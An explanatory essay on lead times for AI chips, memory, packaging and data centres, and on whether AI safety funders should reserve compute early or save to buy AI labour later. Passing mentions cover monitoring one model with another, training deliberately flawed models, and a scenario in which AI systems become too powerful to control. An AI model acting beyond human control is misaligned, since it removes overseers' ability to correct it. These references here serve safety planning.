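# Lead times for AI hardware and when to invest in computing power for AI safety

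## How AI computing capacity is built, and why timing matters

Modern AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised processors, which their operators install by the tens of thousands in large buildings called data centres. People in the field call the computing power of these machines "compute". A developer needs compute to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well, and then needs more to run the finished model for its users. Models have generally grown more capable as developers trained them with more compute, and investors have paid for a construction boom on the strength of that. Spending on data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry.)

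AI safety, the research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, runs on the same machines. It may need far more of them in the future, especially if AI systems become able to do much of the safety research themselves. But new capacity takes months to years to build, so if funders wait until safety work needs the hardware, it may arrive long after that. How far in advance must someone pay for it?

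### From design to electricity

The leading American designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, but none of them manufactures its own. They hire TSMC, a Taiwanese company that does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI. In a factory called a fab, TSMC builds circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into logic dies, which do the chip's arithmetic.

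AI chips do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply data, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies mounted beside the processor. Three companies make HBM in their own factories: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. In the main version, CoWoS, the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

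Making an AI chip takes months even when every factory is already running. TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before, so a chip that ships in December used fab capacity in late summer.

Nvidia spends around $6,400 to produce one B200, a chip that sells for $30,000 to $40,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900 of that, packaging for $1,100, and the logic dies, which most people would think of as the chip, for only $900. About $1,000 more goes on units that fail in packaging, because their memory and logic can't be recovered. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across all four designers rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

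The designers pay for the components and commit to the purchases years ahead. By late October 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. TSMC and the memory makers normally build their factories with their own money, but this has begun to change. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, has indicated that the company could prepay suppliers to speed up their expansion, and large customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print the circuits.

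Finished chips go into servers, which go into racks with networking gear and cooling. The biggest buyers are the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centre fleets. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* names all of them but Oracle as companies that preorder Nvidia chips years in advance.

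The racks need a building, fibre links, and substations to bring in power from the grid. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Electricity is a small part of the annual cost. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt site that pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, runs its servers at 71% of capacity and loses another 14% to overheads such as cooling. Its electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, out of a total annual cost of $8.5 billion. But a site can't run without a grid connection or a generator, so power can delay a project for reasons that have little to do with its price.

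OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the AI laboratories at the end of the supply chain, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) treats this as a central business risk, because a lab can lose its margins by buying too much or its customers by buying too little.

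Much of the money for computing capacity comes from lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) analyzes a deal in which Anthropic committed to a five-year lease on more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors to buy the racks, which it leases to Anthropic. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to absorb part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over more than a year, as the racks arrive. A buyer can therefore secure compute early by signing a commitment before most of the money is spent, provided that lenders trust the buyer to pay or a richer party backs the commitment.

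### Lead time

Lead time is the time from a credible commitment to pay for new capacity until that capacity delivers usable output. Both the start and the end are hard to date precisely. In a footnote to an essay on why compute growth may slow, Epoch AI measures a fab's lead time from when investors can credibly signal that they will fund it, and admits that this is vague. An announcement, a signed contract and a first deposit could each count as the start, and they may be months apart.

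The end point is also unclear, because a new fab's first wafers may contain few working chips. The share of working chips rises over a period called the ramp, so the end could be set anywhere between first production and full output. The same uncertainty arises after chips are sold, because they take time to install. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (an older AI chip used as a yardstick). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million of those were working if chips take one quarter to get from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. The cloud company CoreWeave gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and as "within weeks" later that year.

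Comparing two published lead times therefore requires checking what each one measures. The Epoch AI essay itself uses the term more broadly in its main text, for the whole span from planning an AI project to deploying the model. This ambiguity matters less than it might because lead times vary so much between kinds of capacity. The essay's estimates range from nearly zero for renting a modest number of chips to four or five years for a new leading-edge fab. The delays don't simply add up, because a company can build a data centre while its chips are in production. The opening date depends on which part is finished last.

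### Stock, flow and elasticity

Compute can mean the stock of chips already installed or the flow of chips added each quarter. Analysts usually express both in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

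The flow of new AI compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the flow keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody scraps old chips, the total stock will grow at the same rate. Chips from the last twelve months would then make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all compute. Chips from the last two years would make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%, so most of the compute in use two years from now would be on chips that don't exist yet.

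A user who wants more compute can have new capacity built or take over capacity that already exists. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. The deal gave Anthropic a lot more compute without adding to the world's total. Taking over existing capacity skips most of the lead time, but it requires an owner willing to give that capacity up, and it leaves less for others.

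Further up the supply chain, AI chip designers face the same choice between outbidding other buyers and adding new production. The four big designers took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. But they took over 90% of the packaging and the high-bandwidth memory, so they had almost nobody left to outbid, and more supply had to come from new production lines.

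Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage rise in price that caused it, over a stated period. If a 10% higher price leads to 10% more chips within a year, the one-year elasticity is 1. If it leads to only 1% more, the elasticity is 0.1. For AI chips the short-run figure is probably low, since the factories for the scarcest parts already run near their limits and new ones take years to build. All three memory makers have effectively sold their output. Nvidia, which has more money to spend than almost any other buyer, expects the memory shortage to last through the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028, CIO Dive reported. Over five years the elasticity should be much higher, because high prices now help pay for new factories that can be producing by then.

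Elasticity measures only the additional chips that a higher price brings, so the supply of chips can grow fast without being very elastic. This year's extra chips come largely from orders and factory plans made in earlier years, and most of them would have arrived even at last year's prices. By late May 2026, the price of renting a GPU (the type of processor that Nvidia sells) for an hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, even as the stock of chips grew rapidly.

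### Compute for safety, and who might buy it

Safety-relevant compute is computing power used for research or monitoring meant to make AI systems safe. Its three main uses require hardware at different times.

Researchers train small models with deliberate flaws, test large ones for dangerous behaviour, and study models' internal activity to work out how they reach their answers, a field called interpretability. These experiments tend to need more computing power as the models under study get larger. Companies also monitor AI systems already in use, for example by having one model check what another is doing and flag anything suspicious. Monitoring needs computing power whenever the systems are running, and the amount grows with use.

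The remaining use is to run AI systems that do safety research themselves. Here, spending on compute buys AI labour and replaces spending on salaries. This use could grow the most suddenly. Many people in the field expect, or at least fear, an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Safety researchers would then want to run a great many of these systems at short notice. All three uses need the same chips as commercial work such as selling chatbots or writing advertisements, so safety work has no separate supply to draw on.

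AI companies have by far the largest budgets of the possible spenders. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The five largest hyperscalers together will spend nearly $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to a forecast in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). These sums cover everything the companies build, and the companies decide what share goes to safety work.

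Philanthropic budgets are orders of magnitude smaller. The largest funder in a table of the main AI safety funders compiled by Manifund, a grant-making platform, is Coefficient Giving, which gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. The expected 2026 donations in the table total roughly $1.9 billion, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. A megawatt of compute costs its owner $8.5 million a year, so the full $1.9 billion would run about 220 megawatts, compared with the 1,900 megawatts OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025.

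Philanthropic funding for AI safety could rise steeply. The OpenAI Foundation pledged in March to grant $1 billion within a year across all its causes (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*), and Manifund's table puts its AI safety giving for 2026 at $250 million. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and it will not all arrive at once, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

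Potential spending by governments is the hardest to estimate. A large state could outspend every foundation on the list. But governments now own only a small share of the relevant machines. Companies hold 80% of AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019, according to research cited in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. A government that wanted compute for safety in a hurry would mostly have to buy, rent or requisition it from a company.

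There are four main views on when these spenders should pay. The first is that they should secure capacity early, by buying or reserving chips well before safety work needs them. The second is that large donors should keep most of their money invested for now and spend it on AI labour during the intelligence explosion. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss this view in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for the third, which is to spend much more of that money beforehand, on people and organisations that need years to grow. The fourth is that safety funders should avoid adding to the demand for chips at all, because their orders could help speed up the technology that worries them.

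## The case for securing computing capacity early

Suppose safety work will need a great deal of computing power at some future date. Funders can have new capacity running by then only if they commit the money early enough to cover the lead time for building it. After that point, they can only bid for machines that already exist or that someone else has ordered, so any chips they get are taken from the supply available to other buyers.

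The argument is strongest if T is the start of an intelligence explosion, because AI companies would then want the same chips as safety researchers, to speed up their own research. A donor who had saved billions for that moment could still find few chips for sale.

### The cut-off dates

Suppose T is the end of 2029. A new leading-edge fab takes three to five years, so the latest useful date to commit to one falls between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, a period that is nearly over. The table shows the same calculation for other kinds of capacity and for two other values of T. Most of the lead times are Epoch AI's estimates.

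| What the money pays for | Lead time | Cut-off if T is end of 2028 | Cut-off if T is end of 2029 | Cut-off if T is end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leading-edge fab | 3–5 years | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | End of 2024 to end of 2026 | End of 2027 to end of 2029 |
| Major fab upgrade | About 2 years | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
| Data centre | 1–2 years | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | End of 2027 to end of 2028 | End of 2030 to end of 2031 |
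| Finished chips | About 6 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Rented chips | Near zero | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2032 |

Only the top three rows describe new capacity. Buying or renting finished chips mostly determines who uses them. A data centre that opens in 2029 needs chips from factories whose own cut-off fell in 2027 or earlier. A funder who commits in 2028 can therefore add a building and its power supply by the end of 2029, but can do very little to increase the world's supply of chips by then.

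The near-zero lead time for renting applies only to investments below about $30 million. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's cloud service initially let customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks, while Google's limit was 1,024 TPUs. A safety programme that wanted to spend $1 billion on compute at T would need to negotiate a contract well beforehand and have people who know how to use that much hardware. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, a list of options for safety donors, identifies the need for deals with compute providers and for working infrastructure as limits that money alone doesn't remove.

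### If the date is uncertain

Nobody knows T, and plausible estimates fall on both sides of the cut-offs. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP also cites a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR in which AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If the company leaders are right, it is already too late for a new fab and nearly too late for an upgrade. If T is the end of 2032, a funder could wait another year before deciding on even the slowest fab, and learn more in the meantime.

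A commitment made at date t is in time only if T falls after t + L, so a funder can weigh the commitment by the probability that this happens. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*. If those are end-of-year figures and T is the date such AI arrives, a data centre committed to now and opened by the end of 2028 has at least a 75% chance of being in time. For a fab that takes five years, the chance is about 62% if the probability rises evenly between the two forecast dates. The fab's long lead time therefore doesn't rule it out on these odds, though it would on the company leaders' dates.

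Safety work will presumably still need compute after T, so capacity that opens late would still be useful. Forethought's researchers also argue that donors shouldn't treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline for spending. But capacity that opens a year late misses the first year of need, which could be the most important.

Buying chips too early is also a risk. A funder who buys chips for 2029 but turns out to need them in 2033 will own four-year-old hardware, whereas a factory keeps making new chips. Uncertainty about T therefore favours paying for production, or for a reservation that the buyer can renew, over stockpiling chips. Memory makers already sell something like a renewable reservation. Samsung signs customers for five years and then extends the contract by a year every year, as 박 (2026) explains in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (a comparison of the three makers' long-term contracts).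 The buyer always has about five years of supply ahead and doesn't have to guess the exact year of greatest need.

### Just Compute and other proposals

Tyler John's *Just Compute* comes closest to applying this reasoning to safety philanthropy. John proposed a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy cutting-edge chips and give academics and other nonprofits time on them. The chips would support AI safety, AI ethics and AI for science, and donors could earmark their gifts for particular fields. John expected the nonprofit to let good researchers do socially useful work without joining a big AI company, and hoped it would slow those companies down a little by using up chips they would otherwise have bought.

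Readers asked why the same organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and vet grant applicants, when researchers given cash could rent from any cloud or spend the money on something other than compute. One respondent argued that future GPU hours might be underpriced. If AI systems learn to automate valuable research, GPU time will be worth far more, and a grant fixed in dollars will buy less of it. Owning the chips would protect a nonprofit against this, though the respondent acknowledged that there might be cleverer ways to bet on the price.

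John then conceded that running a data centre was "likely way too much overhead". He had initially worried that compute might not be reliably available later, and that renting from a cloud provider would displace its other customers, when the aim was to take chips from the AI companies. The first concern remains, but a long contract with a cloud provider could secure future computing time without the nonprofit having to run a data centre.

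Smaller versions of the idea exist. The Center for AI Safety lends researchers time on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, and pays a team to support them, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* (2026) proposes spending part of the coming wave of donations on durable research equipment that members could borrow, as from a tool library. A follow-up, *What research commons can learn from UBI*, applies this to pooled compute for safety. A reader objected that if anyone could use the machines, almost all of the time would go to projects the funder didn't care about. The author agreed that each user's share and the type of work had to be limited, but still wanted to avoid having committees judge proposals. The Counterfactual, a newsletter, calls for dedicated safety clusters and an endowment, but would put its first billions into media and politics.

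*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes grants that grow once there is evidence that a research team's automated methods work. The funder and the team would agree in advance on what evidence is needed. A first-year grant might be $5 million, including $3 million for compute. This protects the funder from paying for methods that fail. But if the evidence arrives in 2029, the larger grant will come after every cut-off for new capacity. The plan would work better with an early reservation of capacity that the funder could sell if the methods didn't work.

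AI companies make the same argument to governments. In May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the leaders of Congress that the government should secure access now to the compute it will need later, because AI models improve within months and new compute takes much longer (Lehane 2026). Lehane compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's store of oil for shortages. The letter's best example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It was already in place when OpenAI's o3 model became available, so researchers there could run the model securely. The letter concerns national security in general, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the government buying more AI. The timing argument is still sound, and a government could act on it at a larger scale than any charity could.

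The United States has spent very little on public compute for research. According to an analysis cited by Lawfare, private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power.

### Adding chips or taking a share of them

The weakest step in the case for early buying is the assumption that an early order leads someone to build more. At $44 billion per gigawatt, a $1 billion order from a safety funder would pay for about 23 megawatts. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026 and 50 in 2027. The order would be less than a thousandth of either year's additions.

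In 2023, a nonprofit funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb bought 24,000 H100s for about $500 million and planned to lease them cheaply to AI companies (Reuters, *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips*, 2023). Chips were scarce, and Nvidia would almost certainly have sold these to someone else, so the effect of the purchase was to change who controlled them. By the end of 2025, they made up about 0.1% of the computing power that chip companies had sold.

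A charity's small order adds the same fraction of new production as a hyperscaler's large one. If a funder orders 1,000 extra chips, the price rises slightly, so manufacturers produce more and other buyers buy fewer. The share of the order that comes from new production is Es / (Es + Ed), where Es is the elasticity of supply and Ed is the elasticity of other buyers' demand, expressed as a positive number. If, for illustration, Es is 0.1 and Ed is 1, about 90 of the 1,000 chips are new and the rest would have gone to other buyers. If the funder orders several years ahead and Es has time to reach 1, 500 are new. The cut-off at T minus L simplifies this by treating the elasticity of supply as high before the cut-off and zero after it.

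The formula also shows that John's two aims conflict. An order takes chips from AI companies only to the extent that manufacturers don't make more chips to fill it. A funder who wants more compute in the world should therefore order as early as possible, but leaving AI companies with less requires buying when manufacturers can't increase supply.

Long-term contracts, as well as price, determine who gets scarce parts. By October 2026, memory makers had committed up to 70% of their capacity to contracts lasting three to five years (Han 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). Whether an early payment changes what they build depends on what limits their production.

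Memory makers hesitate to expand partly because they fear a glut. They have repeatedly expanded in a boom and finished their factories as demand collapsed, and Micron lost $5.3 billion in 2023. A guaranteed purchase moves that risk to the customer. Micron's five-year contracts are "take-or-pay", so customers must buy the chips or hand over cash, and CNA's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle* describes them as a way for customers to underwrite its new factories. By the end of July, 14 of these contracts guaranteed a minimum of about $100 billion in purchases, and customers had put down $18 billion in cash deposits, according to 박. The contracts probably add capacity, because Micron can build with less fear of empty factories, but they don't add it quickly. Micron still expected supplies to stay tight until at least 2027. An investment manager quoted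 by CNA warned that customers might renegotiate or abandon the contracts if demand weakened, so factory planners can't treat the purchases as certain.

Prepayment adds capacity if the supplier is short of money. 아시아경제's *돈 먼저 낼 테니 물건만 달라* (2026) (roughly, "We'll pay first, just give us the goods") reports an industry expectation that Samsung and SK Hynix will use customers' advances to expand production. But SK Hynix already has plenty of cash, and it was wary of customers' offers to fund new production lines. Such deals could tie it to particular buyers and oblige it to charge them less, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms*. One person familiar with the talks said that available capacity was "essentially zero" whatever the offer. An advance to a company with enough cash may secure the buyer a place in the queue for the next factory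 without making that factory bigger or getting it built sooner.

Financing a supplier directly makes more sense further up the chain, where firms have been slower to believe in the boom. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and has only recently accepted that it should plan to supply about 100 machines a year by 2030. Patel thinks giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand "would change things", but that every other company in the supply chain would also need money to expand. He doesn't expect anyone to do this in the next few years. Even if a donor did, the extra chips would go to whoever paid most for them, which increasingly means OpenAI and Anthropic. Patel expects the two companies to take 40% to 50% of new compute in 2027. To help safety work, the donor would also have to secure a claim on some of the extra chips.

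Smaller funders have a better opportunity in data centres. Patel says customers sign up for most compute well before it exists, and cloud companies borrow against the signed contracts, much as in Anthropic's TPU lease. A safety funder with good credit could therefore get a site built by promising to rent it. Patel puts the usual cost of a megawatt at $10 million to $15 million a year, so 100 megawatts for five years would cost $5 billion to $7.5 billion. The site would be new, but most of its chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

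Donors could secure more capacity with the same money by guaranteeing other people's investments. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* suggests that the foundation, whose stake in OpenAI it values at $180 billion, should use its assets this way. Its examples are mostly insurance and promises to buy new products, but the same method would work for a cloud company that agreed to reserve part of a site for safety research. The foundation would pay only if the project failed. But data centre projects are most likely to fail in a crash in AI spending, when the foundation's OpenAI shares would also have lost much of their value. Donors who hold Anthropic shares would have the same problem.

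For most safety funders, an early commitment would mainly reserve a share of chips that the industry was going to make anyway. This is a weaker claim than the subtraction seems to support, but it may be enough, because the world's total compute will matter to safety researchers at T only through its effect on how much they can use. Safety organisations could also pool their orders to get a better place in the queue. The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI 'grid'* (2026) describes Amp, a company that buys computing power from data centre operators to share among startups and universities, which would struggle to get it on their own.

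AI companies have a cheaper option because they already control the chips. A company could promise now that a fixed share of its compute will go to safety research once its AI systems can do most of its research. IFP proposes that governments encourage something similar by setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and giving companies incentives to move computing power and staff to safer uses when they cross one. Redirecting existing chips requires no construction and almost no lead time. The promise would have to be binding, since the company would be giving up the compute just when it would be most useful for the company's own research.

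## The case for saving now and buying AI labour later

Anyone who reserves chips in 2026 pays for them years before the arrival of the AI systems that would make them most useful to safety researchers. MacAskill and Davidson would prefer that most large donors wait. They argued this on 30 July 2026 on a podcast from Forethought, where both are senior research fellows. The conversation was informal, and the research they discussed was still at an early stage.

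### From investment returns to late spending

MacAskill and Davidson think that donors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it, because markets don't seem to have priced in AI's effect on the economy. Over four years, a tenfold return would require growth of about 78% a year, and a hundredfold return about 216%.

Those rates are extraordinary, and picking the right investments may be hard. On the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Thomas Larson and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discuss why the most popular AI stocks might underperform. Even if AI transforms the economy, competition could keep any one company's profits low. Still, a donor saving for an intelligence explosion can accept some of this risk, because if AI stalls and the shares crash, the donor will also have less need for the money.

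High returns justify waiting only if the money is still useful once AI matches human abilities. MacAskill and Davidson think it would be, so they reject AGI as a deadline for spending. Part of the case comes from an earlier paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. During those years people would face many hard decisions, including about new bioweapons, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space, so donors would still have plenty to spend on after AGI arrived.

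Funders who save now could also spend much faster later. A charity whose budget grows tenfold can't quickly find, train and manage ten times as many good researchers. But if an AI system can do a researcher's job, its operator can run as many copies as the hardware allows, so hiring would no longer limit growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of AI workers the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold and the work each unit of it could do was growing about tenfold. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

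The tenfold figure comes from falling prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount. A donor who waits therefore hopes that the savings will grow and that each dollar will buy more work.

MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", when AI can do intellectual work cheaply but large institutions haven't yet adapted. A donor who acts quickly could have AI systems research biodefence, information security and interpretability, or neglected subjects such as population ethics.

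They conclude that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund argues for 30% to 50%. For a donor with $10 billion, 5% is $500 million. If the other $9.5 billion grew tenfold, the donor would have $95 billion to spend later, which is 190 times the $500 million given away earlier.

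MacAskill wants donors to keep giving in the meantime. Manifund quotes him as saying that good opportunities now total perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He thinks the best use of money today is often whatever will let donors give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. A contract for future computing power could do that, so his view is compatible with some early spending on hardware.

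He and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This is probably because a few thousand dollars won't use up today's best opportunities, while a few billion might.

### What could go wrong with waiting

A donor's values may drift over a long saving period. Forethought suggests that donors could protect against this by irrevocably handing control of the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. It would be harder to solve the problem by contract if new donors crowded out the old ones, or if a richer world offered worse opportunities for philanthropy.

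MacAskill himself worries that the argument might fail if philanthropy can grow only through a series of real-world lessons, in which a funder backs a project, sees what happens and then backs a better one. AI systems could speed up the thinking between those steps, but they couldn't make the results come in sooner. On that view, a foundation that gave away little before 2029 would begin its largest programme with little practice.

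There is also a limit to how much AI labour can speed up research. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving in 2024, explained that solving a deep theoretical problem may take three or four insights, each of which depends on the one before. A hundred AI systems working in parallel may reach each insight sooner, but they still have to find them in order. Diplomacy and the manufacture of protective equipment can be slow for other reasons, so Cotra would start on work with long lead times now.

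### How much money could be waiting

The saving view matters more if donors have far more money than safety organisations can use. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman estimated in 2026 that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety philanthropy, mostly from people with Anthropic shares. Another person whose judgement Stein-Perlman respected put it at about $40 billion. Safety nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year. The good opportunities that remained were several times worse than the average existing grant, and doubling the rate of spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar again.

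Stein-Perlman concluded that donors had around 30 times as much money as they could spend on safety organisations. The ratio is so high partly because it allows for investment returns. Stein-Perlman estimated that about $2 billion today could fund grants of $1 billion a year for eight years, since the money for later years can grow until it is needed. That works if investments double every year, because the eight terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... add up to just under 2. At lower returns, the same grants would require more money today.

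Stein-Perlman thought donors might be able to spend nearly unlimited sums on AI labour for safety research during an intelligence explosion, or on control of distant galaxies afterwards, if property rights survived and wealth could buy such things. Stein-Perlman ranked buying galaxies below current safety grants and was very unsure about buying AI labour. Even if buying AI labour turned out to be important, donors might not be able to spend $10 billion or more in today's money on it effectively.

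Despite this, Stein-Perlman advised donors to spend more now. If tens of billions are coming anyway, and the people who control them have similar aims, an extra billion spent today hardly reduces what will be available later. An individual donor can therefore expect AI labour to be a very good purchase and still have little reason to save for it. MacAskill's 5% makes more sense as advice to all large donors together, because someone has to save the money that will pay for AI labour.

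### Paying AI systems to do safety research

Cotra arrived at a similar plan from grantmaking practice. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money was going to salaries. Within a few years, AI systems might do the work better than most of its human grantees, and Cotra argued that the money should then go mainly to renting GPUs or paying for access to AI models.

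The leading AI companies already plan to use their own systems for safety research, but Cotra noted that they had made no commitments about how much. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety because of competitive pressure to improve its products. A donor who could pay for another 100 would then double the effort. If the company assigned half its AI labour to safety, the same purchase would increase the effort by 0.2%. The value of saved money therefore depends heavily on how much AI labour the companies assign to safety.

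The case for saving also depends on how the intelligence explosion unfolds. Cotra's plan needs a period of at least six months to a year in which AI systems can do valuable safety research but are not yet too powerful to control, and people must notice that it has begun. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to spend the money. The first systems to speed up AI research might also be bad at other work. Cotra expected AI to help first with the safety research that most resembles ordinary machine learning, and to be worse at moral philosophy and policy design. AI labour might therefore become useful later for the neglected subjects on MacAskill and Davidson's list.

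Foundations would have to make decisions much faster too. At Coefficient Giving, a junior employee usually proposed a grant, which then went through two to four layers of approval. Cotra doubted that this process would suit a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, worried that donors would hesitate because they feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm, and Cotra agreed that this was plausible.

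Cotra's answer was to practise. A funder can keep testing whether AI can do its grantees' work, record its AI spending separately, and check whether AI's share of its spending rises as the systems improve. This would also give donors some of the experience that MacAskill fears they can't acquire quickly.

### Will the compute be for sale?

Forethought's outline of the argument lists several objections, but the price of compute isn't one of them. AI labour runs on chips, so the argument for saving assumes that a donor with money but no earlier claim on hardware can still buy large amounts of work from AI systems close to the best in existence, and that the price won't have risen enough to cancel the benefits of waiting.

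Suppose a donor's savings grow by a factor of R, the price of computing power rises by a factor of P, and the useful work from each unit of computing power increases by a factor of E. A dollar saved now will then buy R × E / P times as much AI work as a dollar spent on AI today. If R and E are both 10 and the price of computing power stays the same, the donor gets 100 times as much work by waiting. If the price rises tenfold, the donor gets 10 times as much, and if it rises a hundredfold, the donor gets the same amount as by spending today.

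But E helps to determine P. If better models let a chip do ten times as much valuable work, other buyers will be willing to pay much more for it. Competition might then raise the price of compute about as fast as the models improve, especially if manufacturers can't increase supply in time. The fall in AI prices since 2022 is a poor guide to what donors would pay during an intelligence explosion, because it happened while the supply of chips was growing rapidly and AI systems were not yet competing to do most of the world's research.

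AI companies would be among the other buyers. Cotra pointed out that a company selling computing time to a foundation gives up the chance to use the same chips to train more powerful AI. The company might value that chance so highly that the price would be "way too steep" for a donor.

The donors' combined purchases could also be large enough to raise the price of computing power. If the whole $100 billion in Stein-Perlman's estimate grew tenfold to $1 trillion, it would rent 100 gigawatts for a year at $10 million per megawatt, the low end of Dylan Patel's range. That is more than the 80 gigawatts Patel expects the world to add in 2026 and 2027 together. Spread over five years, the money would still rent 20 gigawatts at a time. The world will have more computing power by then, but donors on this scale could not assume they would pay today's price.

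A company that got far enough ahead might also refuse to sell its best models' labour at any price, keeping those models for its own use and offering customers something weaker. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra bet that AI labour would be for sale at the start of an intelligence explosion, because the leading companies would be within about a month of each other and under pressure from investors to earn revenue. If progress then speeds up, the company that reaches each stage first could pull further ahead and need its customers less. Saved money may therefore be most useful early in the explosion, and a donor who hesitates for a few months could miss the best time to buy.

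### Saving in assets that rise with the price of compute

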